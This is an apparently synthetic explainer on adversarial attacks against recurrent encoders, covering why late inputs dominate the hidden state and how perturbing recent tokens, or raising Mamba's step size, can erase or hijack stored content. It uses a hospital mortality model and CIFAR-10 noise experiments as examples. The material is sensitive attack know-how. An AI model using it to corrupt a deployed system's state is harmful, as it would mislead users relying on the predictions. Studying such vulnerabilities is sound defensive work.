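# Recurrent encoders under attack: why late inputs dominate the latent state

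## What is a recurrent encoder, and what does it mean to corrupt its state?

A recurrent encoder is a neural network that reads a sequence one item at a time and compresses what it has read into a hidden state, which is a fixed-length list of numbers. At each step, the network computes a new state from the old one and the next item. The component that uses the encoder's output, such as a classifier or a second network that writes a translation, usually receives only the states. Someone who can change a few items in the sequence can therefore change the states and everything computed from them.

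Hospital records make a convenient running example. Sun, Tang and colleagues (2018), in *Identify Susceptible Locations in Medical Records via Adversarial Attacks*, trained a recurrent encoder to predict whether an intensive-care patient would die in hospital. Each patient's record is a table of 19 measurements (six vital signs such as heart rate, and 13 laboratory values such as sodium and creatinine) over 48 hours, or 912 numbers. A layer of 128 units processes the table hour by hour, and two further layers turn the result into a probability of death. Given one patient who died and one who survived, the network assigned the higher risk to the patient who died about 91 times in 100.

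Hospital stays differ in length, so the researchers aligned the records at the end, cutting the early hours from long stays and adding filler before short ones. The median record had 32 hours of data, so at least half of the tables begin with 16 or more hours of filler. This matters for any comparison between early and late hours in this dataset.

### The update, in three versions

The general rule fits on one line:

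```
h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t)
```

Here x_t holds the 19 measurements of hour t, h_t is the state after that hour, and f is the same function at every step, with weights learned in training. Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder–Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation*, used such an encoder on phrases and took the last state as the summary of the phrase. One advantage was that the encoder could handle phrases of different lengths, because the recurrence runs for one step per item. An earlier network for the same job had a fixed input of seven words and padded shorter phrases with zeros. However, the recurrent encoder's state has the same number of coordinates whether it summarizes five hours or 500.

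In the plain recurrent neural network (RNN), f is a weighted sum followed by a squashing function:

```
h_t = tanh(W x_t + U h_{t-1} + b)
```

The matrix W mixes the new measurements into the state, U carries over the old state, b is a constant offset, and the hyperbolic tangent keeps each coordinate between −1 and 1. Since U is generally a full matrix, each coordinate of the new state depends on every coordinate of the old one. This dependence, called hidden-state coupling, means a disturbance in one coordinate can spread to the whole state. Every update also recomputes all the coordinates, so nothing in the formula protects old content.

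The long short-term memory network (LSTM), a design from the 1990s, adds a second vector, the cell state c_t, and three gates that control it. In the notation of Pöppel, Prudnikova and colleagues (2024), in *xLSTM*, with the gates written out:

```
f_t = σ(W_f x_t + R_f h_{t-1} + b_f)      forget gate
i_t = σ(W_i x_t + R_i h_{t-1} + b_i)      input gate
o_t = σ(W_o x_t + R_o h_{t-1} + b_o)      output gate
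z_t = tanh(W_z x_t + R_z h_{t-1} + b_z)   candidate content
c_t = f_t ⊙ c_{t-1} + i_t ⊙ z_t           cell state
h_t = o_t ⊙ tanh(c_t)                     hidden state
```

The function σ keeps each gate between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. The forget gate sets what share of the old cell is kept, the input gate sets how much of the candidate is added, and the output gate sets how much of the cell passes into h_t. Suppose one cell coordinate is 2, the forget gate is 0.9, the input gate is 0.5, and the candidate is −1. The new value is 0.9 × 2 + 0.5 × (−1) = 1.3, which includes 90% of the old value. With the forget gate at 0, only the candidate's contribution of −0.5 remains.

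An LSTM thus carries both h_t and c_t from step to step. In *A Way out of the Odyssey*, Longpre, Pradhan and colleagues (2016) call h the "fast" state, since each step replaces it completely, and c the "slow" state, since part of it persists. The gated recurrent unit (GRU) of Cho and colleagues is similar but simpler, with no separate cell. Its update gate blends the old state with a candidate state. When its reset gate is near zero, the candidate depends almost entirely on the current input.

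State space models drop the squashing function and keep the update linear in the old state:

```
h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t
```

A_t sets how much of each stored coordinate remains, and B_t sets how the new item enters. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2025) write the best-known members of the family in this form in *Understanding and Mitigating Bottlenecks of State Space Models*. S4 uses the same A and B at every step. Mamba computes both from the current input, using a positive step size Δ_t. It multiplies the old state by exp(Δ_t A), where A has negative entries, and the new write by Δ_t, so a large Δ_t shrinks the old memory and enlarges the new write. In Mamba language models, A_t is diagonal with entries between 0 and 1, so each coordinate fades on its own, which is why old inputs lose influence. The hidden-state coordinates mix between layers, not within a layer.

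Linear attention belongs to the same family, although its name suggests otherwise. Its state is a matrix S_t that stores pairs of vectors, a "key" to look things up by and a "value" to retrieve. The simplest version adds the product k_t v_tᵀ at each step and never removes anything. Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), a recent variant from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, also fades and erases. Hatamizadeh, Choi and Kautz (2026), in *Gated DeltaNet-2*, give its update as:

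```
S_t = (I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ) Diag(α_t) S_{t-1} + β_t k_t v_tᵀ
```

The vector α_t decays each key coordinate at its own rate. The factor in front subtracts the value already stored in the matrix under the key k_t, and the last term writes the new value there. With β_t = 1 and a key of length one, the new value replaces the old one. As in the state space model, the layer applies a linear map to the old state and then adds a write.

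### From states to a representation

After 48 hours the encoder has produced 48 hidden states. The readout is the rule that turns them into the latent representation, a single vector that represents the whole stay. Taking the last state is common, but *Why and when should you pool?* (Maini, Kolluru and colleagues, 2020) describes several alternatives. The table applies the main ones to a toy encoder with a single coordinate and three steps, with states 0.2, 0.9 and 0.4, then repeats the calculation with the third state pushed down to 0.

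| Readout | Rule | Original | Third state at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last state | h_T | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| Mean | average of all h_t | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| Maximum | largest value in each coordinate | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Attention-weighted sum | sum of a_t h_t, with a_t proportional to exp(h_t · q) | 0.59 | 0.53 |

The vector q in the last row is a learned query (1 in this example), and the weights a_t add up to one. The same disturbance erases the first representation but doesn't change the third, so a claim about a recurrent encoder's latent state is incomplete unless it specifies the readout. A bidirectional LSTM also runs a second encoder backwards over the sequence and joins the two final states, so each end of the sequence is the last position for one of the encoders.

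A feedforward encoder maps the whole input to a representation without carrying a state from step to step. Multilayer perceptrons, convolutional networks and Transformer encoders are examples. Such an encoder would process all 912 numbers of the hospital record at once.

### Perturbations, budgets and what the attacker knows

An adversarial perturbation is a change to the input chosen to change the output. *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016) states this as an optimisation problem: for a classifier f and an input x, find the smallest δ for which f(x + δ) differs from f(x). In practice, attackers use an approximate solution because the exact one is often too hard to compute for deep networks.

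Sun and colleagues measure how small an attack is in two ways, by the largest change to any single entry and by the share of entries that change. The attacker's budget is the limit on whichever measure is used. They first rescaled every variable to run from 0 to 1, so a change of 0.15 means 15% of the range that variable covers in the data. A budget of 3% of the positions allows 27 changed entries out of 912. An attack confined to a few entries has to change each of them by more. The researchers preferred few changes because many small ones at once can turn the record into that of a patient with a different disease.

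A word cannot be changed by 0.15, so Papernot and colleagues measure changes to text by counting the words they replace, each with another entry from a 10,000-word dictionary. Budgets from the two settings are not comparable, and a small budget in either setting does not make a change plausible. For example, Sun and colleagues filled gaps in the records with averages before they attacked, so they may have altered a value for a blood test that was never run.

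Attacks also differ in how much access the attacker has to the model. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can compute exactly how the output responds to each entry. For a recurrent network, the attacker first writes the 48 updates out as a chain of 48 layers with shared weights, which Papernot and colleagues describe as unfolding, and then differentiates through the chain. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and look at outputs. Zeroth-order optimisation, a black-box method that Sun and colleagues mention in their survey of earlier work, estimates the same derivatives by nudging an entry up, then down, and comparing the results. One complete estimate for a hospital record would take two queries per entry, or 1,824 in all.

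White-box experiments can therefore overstate what an outsider could do, but they are still a good way to measure sensitivity. Sun and colleagues used theirs this way, to find the measurements in which a small error would do the most harm so that clinicians could check those more carefully.

### Three kinds of damage

The most visible damage is a wrong final output. For example, a dying patient's predicted risk might drop from 0.7 to 0.3, so no alarm goes off.

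The shift in a latent representation is the distance between the vectors for the original and altered records. This distance alone does not determine whether the output changes. If the classifier scores a patient by w · h_T + b, a shift δ in the last state changes the score by w · δ. A large shift at right angles to w leaves the prediction unchanged, while a tiny one along w can flip the prediction for a patient close to the threshold. If the output depends only on the representation, an alteration that makes the output wrong must have shifted the representation. A shift that leaves the output unchanged may still do harm elsewhere if other components use the same vector. In the translation system of Cho and colleagues, for example, the second network received the summary again for every word it produced.

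An encoder loses stored information when different histories end in the same state. For example, if two patients differ only in their creatinine at hour 5, and the input at hour 30 pushes A_t to nearly zero in a state space encoder, their states are practically identical from then on. No classifier that works from the last state can tell these patients apart, but one that uses the mean of all 48 states still could, because the mean includes the earlier states. By contrast, an attack that adds the same fixed vector to every patient's state shifts every representation, perhaps a long way, but loses no information, because anyone who knew the vector could subtract it.

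Classification accuracy is a poor test for this third kind of damage, since the lost detail may not have mattered for the label. A better test is to ask the model for a detail from early in the input. Some loss is normal even without an attacker, because, as Hatamizadeh and colleagues point out, a long text forces many associations into one finite state, where they interfere with each other. An experiment on hidden state poisoning, in which a short input overwrites much of what the state held, therefore needs a comparison with harmless text of the same length.

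### Where recurrent encoders are in use

Recurrent encoders have traditionally been used for time series. Pöppel and colleagues list hydrological models for flood warnings among the applications that still used LSTMs in 2024. But according to *Reverso* (2026), early general-purpose forecasting models such as TimeGPT, TimesFM and Lag-LLaMA were Transformers, as are several later ones. A weakness in recurrent encoders therefore does not necessarily affect forecasting systems in general.

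In control, the hidden state substitutes for information the sensors no longer provide. Pöppel and colleagues give examples from 2022 or earlier: AlphaStar, which played the video game StarCraft II; OpenAI Five, which played Dota 2; and work on the magnetic controller of a nuclear fusion device.

Recurrence has returned at scale in language models. In July 2026 Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3, which Kimi's launch post describes as a 2.8-trillion-parameter model built on KDA, with a context of up to a million tokens (words or pieces of words). The company's release notice, 华尔街见闻's *Kimi K3开放日*, gives the ratio of KDA to attention as three to one. *Competing Learning in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) uses the same ratio in its experiments, repeating a pattern of one attention block followed by three KDA blocks. In November, Yandex released an 80-billion-parameter open model that also combines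 KDA with full attention, as *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports. Other models pair attention with Mamba instead, including Nemotron 3 Super, which *HydraHead* (2026) cites as a Mamba-Transformer hybrid, and the text encoder *MaBERT* (2026).

These models differ from the hospital encoder in two ways that matter for attacks. First, their recurrent layers have no single final readout, because a model that generates text reads the state again for every token it produces. Second, the attention layers can still access individual earlier tokens directly, even if an input has corrupted the state of every recurrent layer in between.

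## Why does the latest input weigh most in the final state?

When a classifier reads the encoder's final state for a 48-hour hospital record, the measurements from hour 48 have gone through one update and those from hour 1 have gone through 48. Repeated updates weaken the influence of early inputs if they shrink the differences between states, but maintain or even increase it if they preserve or stretch those differences. The chain rule expresses this effect as a formula.

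### One factor for every later step

A slight change in a creatinine value at hour s changes the state h_s, which changes h_{s+1}, and so on up to the final state h_T. Each step from one state to the next has a matrix of derivatives, called a Jacobian, whose entry in row i and column j is the rate at which coordinate i of the new state changes with coordinate j of the old one. Multiplying these Jacobians gives the total effect of a small change in h_s on h_T.

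```
∂h_T/∂x_s = J_T J_{T-1} ... J_{s+1} G_s

J_t = ∂h_t/∂h_{t-1}     state Jacobian at step t
G_s = ∂h_s/∂x_s         input Jacobian at step s
```

The product contains T − s state Jacobians, so there are 47 for hour 1, one for hour 47 and none for hour 48. In the plain RNN, J_t = D_t U and G_s = D_s W, where D_t is the diagonal matrix of tanh slopes, 1 − h_t² in each coordinate. In a linear state space model with fixed matrices, the whole expression simplifies to A^(T−s) B, as *WaveSSM* (2026) derives by unrolling the recurrence.

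The norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector, and the norm of a product is at most the product of the norms. So if no state Jacobian has a norm above λ:

```
‖∂h_T/∂x_s‖ ≤ λ^(T−s) ‖G_s‖
```

Miller and Hardt (2019), in *Stable Recurrent Models*, call an encoder stable if it has the contraction property with a single λ below 1 for all states and inputs. This means that if two copies of the encoder start in different states and receive the same input, their states end up at most λ times as far apart as before. A plain RNN is stable if the norm of U is below 1, because the slope of the hyperbolic tangent never exceeds 1. With λ = 0.9, at most 0.9^47, or 0.7%, of hour 1's effect on the state at that hour can remain in the final state.

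*The Cost of Long Memory* (2026) proves the same geometric decay for a general nonlinear recurrence. It also considers a target that follows a power law, where the input j steps back has a weight proportional to j^(−α). With α = 1.5, the input at j = 100 should have a weight of 0.001, but an encoder with a contraction factor of 0.9 can give it at most about 0.00003, ignoring constants. A contracting encoder can therefore be badly suited to tasks where old events lose relevance slowly.

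Trained networks often fail to meet this bound's condition. Every RNN and LSTM that Miller and Hardt trained without constraints was unstable under their definition, although they found that such models often behave like stable ones on the data they receive. The bound also sets only an upper limit on each input's influence, so a lower limit for earlier inputs doesn't guarantee that they matter less. If W gives tiny weights to whatever changed in the last hour, a change in an earlier hour can matter more. When h_T is close to ±1, the slopes in D_T are close to zero, but D_T multiplies the derivative for every hour, so saturation of the last state affects the order of the hours' influence less than one might expect.

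### The same product in training

The same product of state Jacobians also affects training. Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio (2012), in *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks*, split the gradient of the loss into one contribution per step. The contribution of step k contains ∂h_T/∂h_k, which is this product. When it shrinks towards zero, the gradient from distant steps vanishes and the network cannot learn to link an outcome to an early event. When it grows, the gradient explodes.

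Vanishing gradients and fading inputs thus come from the same property of the weights, which shrinks derivatives with respect to both the weights and the data. The problem probably also sustains itself, because a network that begins training with fast decay gets almost no signal from the early hours, so little in the training would slow the decay. A white-box attacker who differentiates with respect to the record gets the same small derivatives for those hours.

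The threshold depends on the steepest slope of the squashing function, which Pascanu and colleagues call γ. This slope is 1 for the hyperbolic tangent and 1/4 for the sigmoid (the σ in the LSTM's gates). They argue that gradients vanish if the norm of the recurrent matrix stays below 1/γ. Gradients can therefore explode only if the norm exceeds 1 in a tanh network or 4 in a sigmoid network, and even then they may not.

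They state this condition for the largest eigenvalue of the matrix, but the inequality in their proof needs the norm, and the two can differ a lot. In a linear network with U = [[0.5, 2], [0, 0.5]], both eigenvalues are 0.5, so every disturbance eventually dies out. But a disturbance of (0, 1) first grows to (2, 0.5), then becomes (2, 0.25), (1.5, 0.125) and (1, 0.06), and is smaller than it was at the start only from the fifth step on. An input that acts on the second coordinate therefore has about twice the effect on the final state if it arrives one or two steps before the end than if it arrives last.

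### A state with one coordinate

The simplest recurrent encoder has a single number as its state and a single weight a:

```
h_t = a h_{t-1} + x_t,   h_0 = 0

h_50 = x_50 + a x_49 + a² x_48 + ... + a^49 x_1
```

The table gives the weights after 50 steps for four values of a.

| a | Weight of first input | Weight of last input | Share of total weight in the last ten inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.0057 | 1 | 65% |
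| 0.99 | 0.61 | 1 | 24% |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 20% |
| 1.05 | 10.9 | 1 | 6% |

The last input has a weight of 1 in every row, and only the weights of earlier inputs change. At a = 0.9, the last input outweighs each of the others but makes up only about a tenth of the total weight. Its share rises to half at a = 0.5, and it would dominate the state on its own only if the weights decayed much faster than they do at 0.9.

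An orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects a vector without changing its length, extends the case a = 1 to many coordinates. *HadamRNN* (2025) analyses networks with such recurrent matrices. Without a squashing function, a change at any step reaches the final state with its original length. With a ReLU, which replaces negative values by zero, the slopes are 0 or 1, so each step can remove part of a change. The first inputs may therefore have less influence than later ones, even though the recurrent matrix preserves length.

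When a is above 1, the order reverses and the first input weighs most. Oymak (2018), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent Learns State Equations with Nonlinear Activations*, draws the same distinction for networks with many units. The system loses past states quickly when the norm of its state matrix is below 1, while in unstable systems the impact of older states may grow over time. A linear encoder cannot run for long with a above 1, because even 1.05 to the power of 1,000 is about 10²¹. *Mamba with Hierarchical Memory* (2026) treats an average decay factor slightly below one as a practical requirement for numerical stability.

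A squashing function keeps the state bounded even with a recurrent weight above 1, which allows the state to retain information about an early input even when its derivative with respect to that input is nearly zero. Consider h_t = tanh(2 h_{t-1} + x_t), starting from zero. If the first input is 0.5 and the rest are zero, the state runs through 0.46, 0.73, 0.90 and 0.95 and settles near 0.957. If the first input is −0.5, the state settles near −0.957. The first input therefore determines the sign of h_50. Yet the derivative of h_50 with respect to x_1 is nearly zero, because each update near either value shrinks a small difference to about a sixth of its size.

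Pascanu and colleagues describe such resting points as attractors, each with a basin of states that lead to it, and note that an input can push the state out of its basin. In the example, a late input has to be below about −1.9 to do that. An input beyond this threshold reverses the sign of the state, which then stays reversed, while one much smaller in magnitude has little effect. An influence score measures the response to a tiny change, so it can understate both how much an early input contributed and how much a large late input could change the state.

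### Spreading and shrinking are separate effects

It is tempting to explain the weight of late inputs by hidden-state coupling, the mixing of coordinates in a plain RNN's update. A matrix with two coordinates shows why that explanation fails. Let the update multiply the state by [[0.6, 0.3], [0.3, 0.6]], and disturb only the first coordinate:

```
(1, 0) → (0.6, 0.3) → (0.45, 0.36) → (0.378, 0.351)
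```

The disturbance spreads to both coordinates while it shrinks. The sum of the coordinates falls by 10% per step, and the difference between them by 70%. After three steps the coordinates are nearly equal, so someone inspecting the state could tell that it was disturbed but could hardly tell in which coordinate the disturbance began.

Decay and coupling can each occur alone. If the update multiplies each coordinate by 0.9, a disturbance of (1, 0) becomes (0.9, 0) and then (0.81, 0), so it decays without spreading. If the update rotates the state by 30 degrees, the same disturbance becomes (0.87, 0.5) and then (0.5, 0.87), so it spreads without shrinking. Only decay makes late inputs weigh more than early ones. Coupling affects how many coordinates a disturbance occupies.

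Whether a single fixed matrix couples two numbers depends partly on the coordinates used. If we track their sum and difference instead, the matrix above multiplies one by 0.9 and the other by 0.3. This change of coordinates stops working when the matrix varies from step to step and no single set of coordinates makes every version diagonal. According to *Diagonal Equivalence in State Space Models* (2026), this is the case in general for DeltaNet and Gated DeltaNet, two linear recurrent layers with the same erasing factor as KDA, I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ.

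With such factors, token order matters. Suppose β = 1 and the stored content is (1, 0). A token with key (1, 0) erases it completely. If a token with key (0.71, 0.71) comes first, it changes the content to (0.5, −0.5). The token with key (1, 0) then removes only the first coordinate, leaving (0, −0.5).

Mamba's diagonal updates do not have this property. *Streaming Recurrent Memory* (2026) gives two reasons for choosing them anyway: the update works element by element, which takes little compute, and stability is simple to enforce. With an unrestricted dense matrix, stability depends on the matrix as a whole, and repeated products can vanish or explode. According to *DeltaProduct* (2025), the drawback is that diagonal updates mix only tokens, while DeltaNet's updates also mix channels, the separate coordinates of the token vectors.

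*Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba* (2025) explains that each input channel in Mamba has its own small state. A disturbance already in one state coordinate stays there until it leaves the layer. A disturbance in the token spreads sooner, because Mamba uses the whole token vector to compute every channel's step size and the write and read vectors that the channels share. Changing one coordinate of the last token can therefore alter how well every channel retains old content.

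### What the last few inputs can reach

An attacker cares about the direction in which an input moves the state, as well as the distance. In a plain RNN with 128 units that reads the 19 hospital measurements, changing the last hour's input by δ adds Wδ to the state before the hyperbolic tangent is applied. Since δ has 19 entries, these shifts span at most 19 of the state's 128 dimensions. The hyperbolic tangent bends this set without adding dimensions.

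Nineteen directions may be enough to change a prediction, because the attacker needs only one with a component along w, the vector the classifier uses for its score, and a set of 19 will usually include one. Forcing the encoder into a particular state, such as another patient's, is much harder and generally requires control over all 128 dimensions.

Control theory describes how additional inputs help. In a linear system h_t = A h_{t-1} + B u_t, the last k inputs can shift the state by any combination of the columns of this matrix:

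```
[ B   AB   A²B   ...   A^(k-1) B ]
```

Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese prove in *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control* that the reachable set stops growing after at most n steps, where n is the number of state coordinates. With 19 inputs per hour and 128 units, changing the inputs in the last six hours can move the state in at most 6 × 19 = 114 independent directions. Full control therefore takes at least seven hours (7 × 19 = 133), and even seven may not be enough. In one of the lectures' examples, A is the identity matrix and B is (1, 1), so every input moves both coordinates by the same amount. If the coordinates start equal, they stay equal however many steps are taken.

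Different decay rates remove that obstacle. If A multiplies the first coordinate by 0.9 and the second by 0.5, two inputs can reach any point, though some points require large inputs. To shift the state by (1, 0), the attacker must add 2.5 at the second-to-last step and −1.25 at the last. If the attacker can change each entry by at most 0.15, the largest shift in that direction is 0.06. Adding 0.15 at both steps shifts the state by (0.285, 0.225), several times as far.

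The ordinary rank doesn't show this imbalance because it counts weak and strong directions equally. *Temporal Rank in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) places the Jacobians for all time steps side by side and computes the stable rank of the combined matrix, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. Weak directions add little to this number. For the two inputs in the example, the ordinary rank is 2 but the stable rank is 1.02, so in practice the attacker can push the final state in roughly one direction.

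Repeating the same change δ at every step is also less useful than varying it. In a linear system, the total shift from repeating δ is a fixed matrix times δ, so it has no more degrees of freedom than a single input. *On the control of recurrent neural networks using constant inputs* (2024) accordingly finds that the rank of B determines the size of the set that a constant input can reach.

Nonlinearity can let an attacker reach more states. In *Further Results on Controllability of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Sontag and Qiao prove that some input can steer a continuous-time tanh network from any state to any other, even through a single input channel, if no row of the input matrix is zero and no two rows are equal or opposite. They also prove that this condition is necessary for steering between neighbouring states without a large detour. But the theorem does not bound the size of the input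 or the time it takes, so it cannot be used to estimate how much a small perturbation to the last few hours of a record could change the final state.

In *Dynamically Computing Adversarial Perturbations for Recurrent Neural Networks*, Deka, Stipanović and Tomlin (2020) use the control view to design an attack. They compute each step's perturbation from the current input and the hidden states, without knowing future inputs, so an attacker could in principle perturb a signal as it arrives. In one test, a GRU with two hidden coordinates classified sine waves by period. A slight perturbation changed its output from the correct class, with over 95% confidence, to a wrong one, with over 99% confidence.

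Deka and colleagues also bound the distance between the disturbed and undisturbed states. The input weights enter this bound linearly and the state weights exponentially, which is the continuous-time counterpart of the Jacobian product. Because the bound uses norms, which are never negative, it cannot shrink over time even when the encoder contracts. For tighter estimates, they use matrix measures, which can be negative and can therefore reflect decay.

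### Late inputs also rescale what is stored

In the scalar encoder an input only adds to the state. In an LSTM it also scales what is already there. Starting from an empty cell, the LSTM update unrolls to:

```
c_T = i_T ⊙ z_T + f_T ⊙ i_{T-1} ⊙ z_{T-1} + f_T ⊙ f_{T-1} ⊙ i_{T-2} ⊙ z_{T-2} + ...
```

In the final state, each hour's contribution is multiplied by the forget gates of all later hours. If every gate is 0.9, only 0.7% of hour 1's contribution remains after hour 48, compared with 62% if every gate is 0.99. If the gate drops to 0.1 in a single late hour, everything stored before that hour falls to a tenth of its value. An input at hour 48 can erase the content of up to 47 hours, compared with at most four for an input at hour 5.

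Writing and erasing also differ in how large their effects can be. The new content i_t ⊙ z_t is always smaller than 1 in size, because the gate lies between 0 and 1 and the candidate between −1 and 1. Erasure scales with what the cell holds. Lowering the forget gate from 0.9 to 0.1 changes a cell value of 2 by 1.6 and a cell value of 20 by 16. The derivative for one cell coordinate and one measurement contains both effects:

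```
∂c_T/∂x_T = c_{T-1} f(1−f) w_f  +  z i(1−i) w_i  +  i(1−z²) w_z
```

Here f, i and z are the gate and candidate values at step T, and the w terms are the weights of that measurement in each. The first term grows with the stored value c_{T-1} and contains f(1−f), which is 0.25 at f = 0.5 but only 0.001 at f = 0.999. Small changes to the input can therefore barely move a forget gate that is almost fully open, so an attacker would need a large change.

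Late inputs can also affect the final state through the output gate. If the last hour's input drives the gate to zero, h_T is also zero, and a classifier that reads only h_T receives no information about the stay. The cell still holds its content, which later steps could use if the record continued.

The gates also depend on h_{t-1}, so a disturbance in the cell can feed back through all of them at the next step, and forget gates below 1 do not guarantee contraction. Miller and Hardt give sufficient conditions under which several LSTM updates taken together contract. These conditions limit the sum of absolute values in each row of every recurrent matrix. If the forget gate can reach 0.9, the limits are 0.1 for the input and output gates, 0.025 for the candidate and 0.01 for the forget gate. All of these limits tighten as the forget gate approaches 1, so the proof allows only small recurrent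 weights in an LSTM with a long memory.

In Mamba, the step size Δ_t controls both writing and erasing, and *Beyond State Capacity* (2026) notes that a high value nearly resets the state. For a coordinate with A = −1, a step size of 5 leaves exp(−5), or about 0.7%, of the old content.

### A theorem for state space models

In a single state space layer, the gates at each step depend only on that step's input. The influence of x_s on the final state therefore has an exact form:

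```
∂h_T/∂x_s = A_T ... A_{s+1} [ ∂(Δ_s b_s)/∂x_s + (∂A_s/∂x_s) h_{s-1} ]
```

The term Δ_s b_s is the new content that step s writes. The first part in the brackets is the change in that content, and the second is the change in how much older content the layer retains. The same product of later decay factors multiplies both.

Wang and colleagues use this split to prove their Theorem 3.1. They assume that the inputs come from a closed and bounded set, that the model's functions are continuous with continuous derivatives, and that every A_t is diagonal with entries strictly between 0 and 1. Let A_max be the largest of those entries at any step. Then the influence score of input s on the output at a later step t satisfies:

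```
|∂y_t/∂x_s| ≤ C · A_max^(t−s)
```

The constant C does not depend on s or t. Real-valued S4, Mamba and several linear attention models meet the assumptions, and an extended version of the result covers complex-valued entries. Plain linear attention does not meet the assumptions because its A_t is the identity matrix, so nothing decays. KDA does not meet them either, because its update is not diagonal. But if every decay factor in KDA stays below some fixed value less than 1, the norm argument gives a similar bound on how long a disturbance in the state lasts. The argument applies because the erasing factor never lengthens a vector when keys have length one and β is between 0 and 1.

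The theorem's strength depends on A_max. The proof's constant also contains the term 1/(1/A_max − 1), which grows without limit as A_max approaches 1.

| A_max | Decay factor after 100 steps | After 1,000 steps | Term in the constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.00003 | below 10⁻⁴⁵ | 9 |
| 0.99 | 0.37 | 0.00004 | 99 |
| 0.999 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 999 |
| 0.9999 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 9,999 |

With A_max = 0.9999, the decay factor would allow the first of 1,000 tokens 90% of the influence of the last, so the exponential decay hardly matters at that length. Because A_max is a maximum, a single slowly decaying coordinate is enough to give this value. A layer with one coordinate at 0.9999 and fifteen at 0.5 has the same A_max as a layer with all sixteen at 0.9999. Mamba's starting values favour faster decay. Wang and colleagues note that the entries of A begin as negative integers. With a step size of 0.1,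 a coordinate with A = −1 retains 90% of its content per step, and one with A = −16 retains 20%. But selection, the dependence of the step size on the input, can then bring A_max closer to 1.

The theorem also doesn't determine which of two inputs has more influence. Suppose that A = −1, an early token has a step size of 1, and ten later tokens each have a step size of 0.001. Together, the later tokens reduce the old content by only 1%, and each adds its own content scaled by 0.001. If the tokens are otherwise alike, the early one contributes about 990 times as much to the final state as any later one. *Sessa* (2026) calls such a stretch of near-zero step sizes a preserve corridor and argues that Mamba retains long-range memory only when it can create one. The corridor protects old content only while every token in it has a small step size, so an attacker can undo the protection by replacing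 one token with another that has a large step size.

Finally, the theorem concerns one layer, and stacking layers changes the weights. If a second scalar encoder with a = 0.9 takes the successive states of the first as its inputs, the original input k steps before the end has a weight of (k + 1) × 0.9^k in the final state. The last input still has a weight of 1, but the inputs eight and nine steps earlier have weights of about 3.9, and the first of 50 inputs has 0.29 instead of 0.0057. Real layers have nonlinear parts and connections that bypass the recurrence, so this is only an illustration, but it fits the results Wang and colleagues got from training Mamba models of different depths. With a context of 2,048 tokens, depth made little difference at first, and models with more than 48 layers did worse than those with 16. With 8,192 tokens, deeper models had an advantage, although the gains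 levelled off and eventually reversed. The researchers attribute the reversal to over-smoothing, in which the representations of different tokens become more alike with each layer.

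## How large is the position effect in trained models, and when does it reverse?

The bounds on early inputs don't determine how much more late inputs matter in a trained network. Wang and colleagues measured this in image classifiers by turning pictures into long sequences and adding noise to the beginning or the end. In most of their recurrent models, noise at the end had a far larger effect. Other studies have found that early inputs matter more, mostly when testing what a model can recall or attacking agents that act at every step.

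### Noise at either end of an image

Wang and colleagues trained four small three-layer models on CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes. The models were Mamba, two other recurrent models called H3 and RWKV, and a Transformer. Each model received an image row by row as a sequence of 1,024 tokens, one per pixel, with three colour values per token. A learned class token followed the last pixel, and a one-layer classifier predicted the class from the model's output at that token. The researchers added no noise to the training images, but at test time they replaced a stretch of tokens with Gaussian noise. The table gives the resulting accuracies.

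| Model | No noise | First 32 tokens | Middle 32 | Last 32 | First 96 | Last 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | 0.674 | 0.658 | 0.515 | 0.126 | 0.647 | 0.098 |
| RWKV | 0.474 | 0.466 | 0.405 | 0.150 | 0.460 | 0.138 |
| H3 | 0.654 | 0.654 | 0.603 | 0.569 | 0.650 | 0.477 |
| Transformer | 0.580 | 0.447 | 0.498 | 0.535 | 0.370 | 0.431 |

Noise in the bottom row of pixels, which is the last 32 tokens, reduced Mamba's accuracy from 0.674 to 0.126, close to the 0.1 expected from guessing among ten classes. Noise in the top row reduced it by less than 0.02. The researchers report the larger drop as 81%, which is relative to the original accuracy; the absolute drop is 55 percentage points. On the same relative scale, noise in the bottom row reduced accuracy by 68% for RWKV, 13% for H3 and 8% for the Transformer.

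Noise in just the last ten tokens, less than a third of a row, reduced Mamba to 0.348 and RWKV to 0.194, while noise in the first ten lowered each by at most 0.01. Even noise in the first 256 tokens, the top quarter of the picture, harmed Mamba less than noise in the last ten, leaving it at 0.597.

The position effect reversed in the Transformer when the stretch of noise was short. Noise in the first row lowered accuracy to 0.447, compared with 0.535 for the last row. Wang and colleagues connect this with earlier findings that Transformers tend to gather information in the leading tokens. With 256 noisy tokens, accuracy was almost the same whether the noise came first (0.263) or last (0.249).

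H3 is also a state space model, yet it lost only 0.085 from noise in the last row. This may be partly because its decay factors are fixed after training, whereas in Mamba a noisy token can also raise the step size and so erase what the state already holds. Input-dependent erasing can't be the whole explanation, though, because the 2023 version of RWKV also has fixed decay rates and fell nearly as far as Mamba.

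The researchers call this an adversarial attack, but they drew the noise at random and did not optimise it against the model. The experiment therefore measures how each position responds to ordinary corruption. An optimised change could do more harm at any position, and it might expose weaknesses in the early tokens that random noise misses. The noise also replaced the pixels completely, so the changes were not small.

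Position in the sequence also coincides with position in the picture, since the first tokens always come from the top edge and the last from the bottom edge. Noise in the middle hurt all three recurrent models more than noise at the start, possibly because the object is usually near the centre, and possibly because the middle tokens are more recent. Reading the same pictures from bottom to top would help separate these explanations. The Transformer results give no evidence that the bottom row is especially informative, since noise there hurt that model least.

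The readout also makes a strong position effect more likely. Wang and colleagues put the class token last to test how well the model carries information from the first pixels to the end. They write that averaging over all positions, or putting the class token in the middle, is generally more robust.

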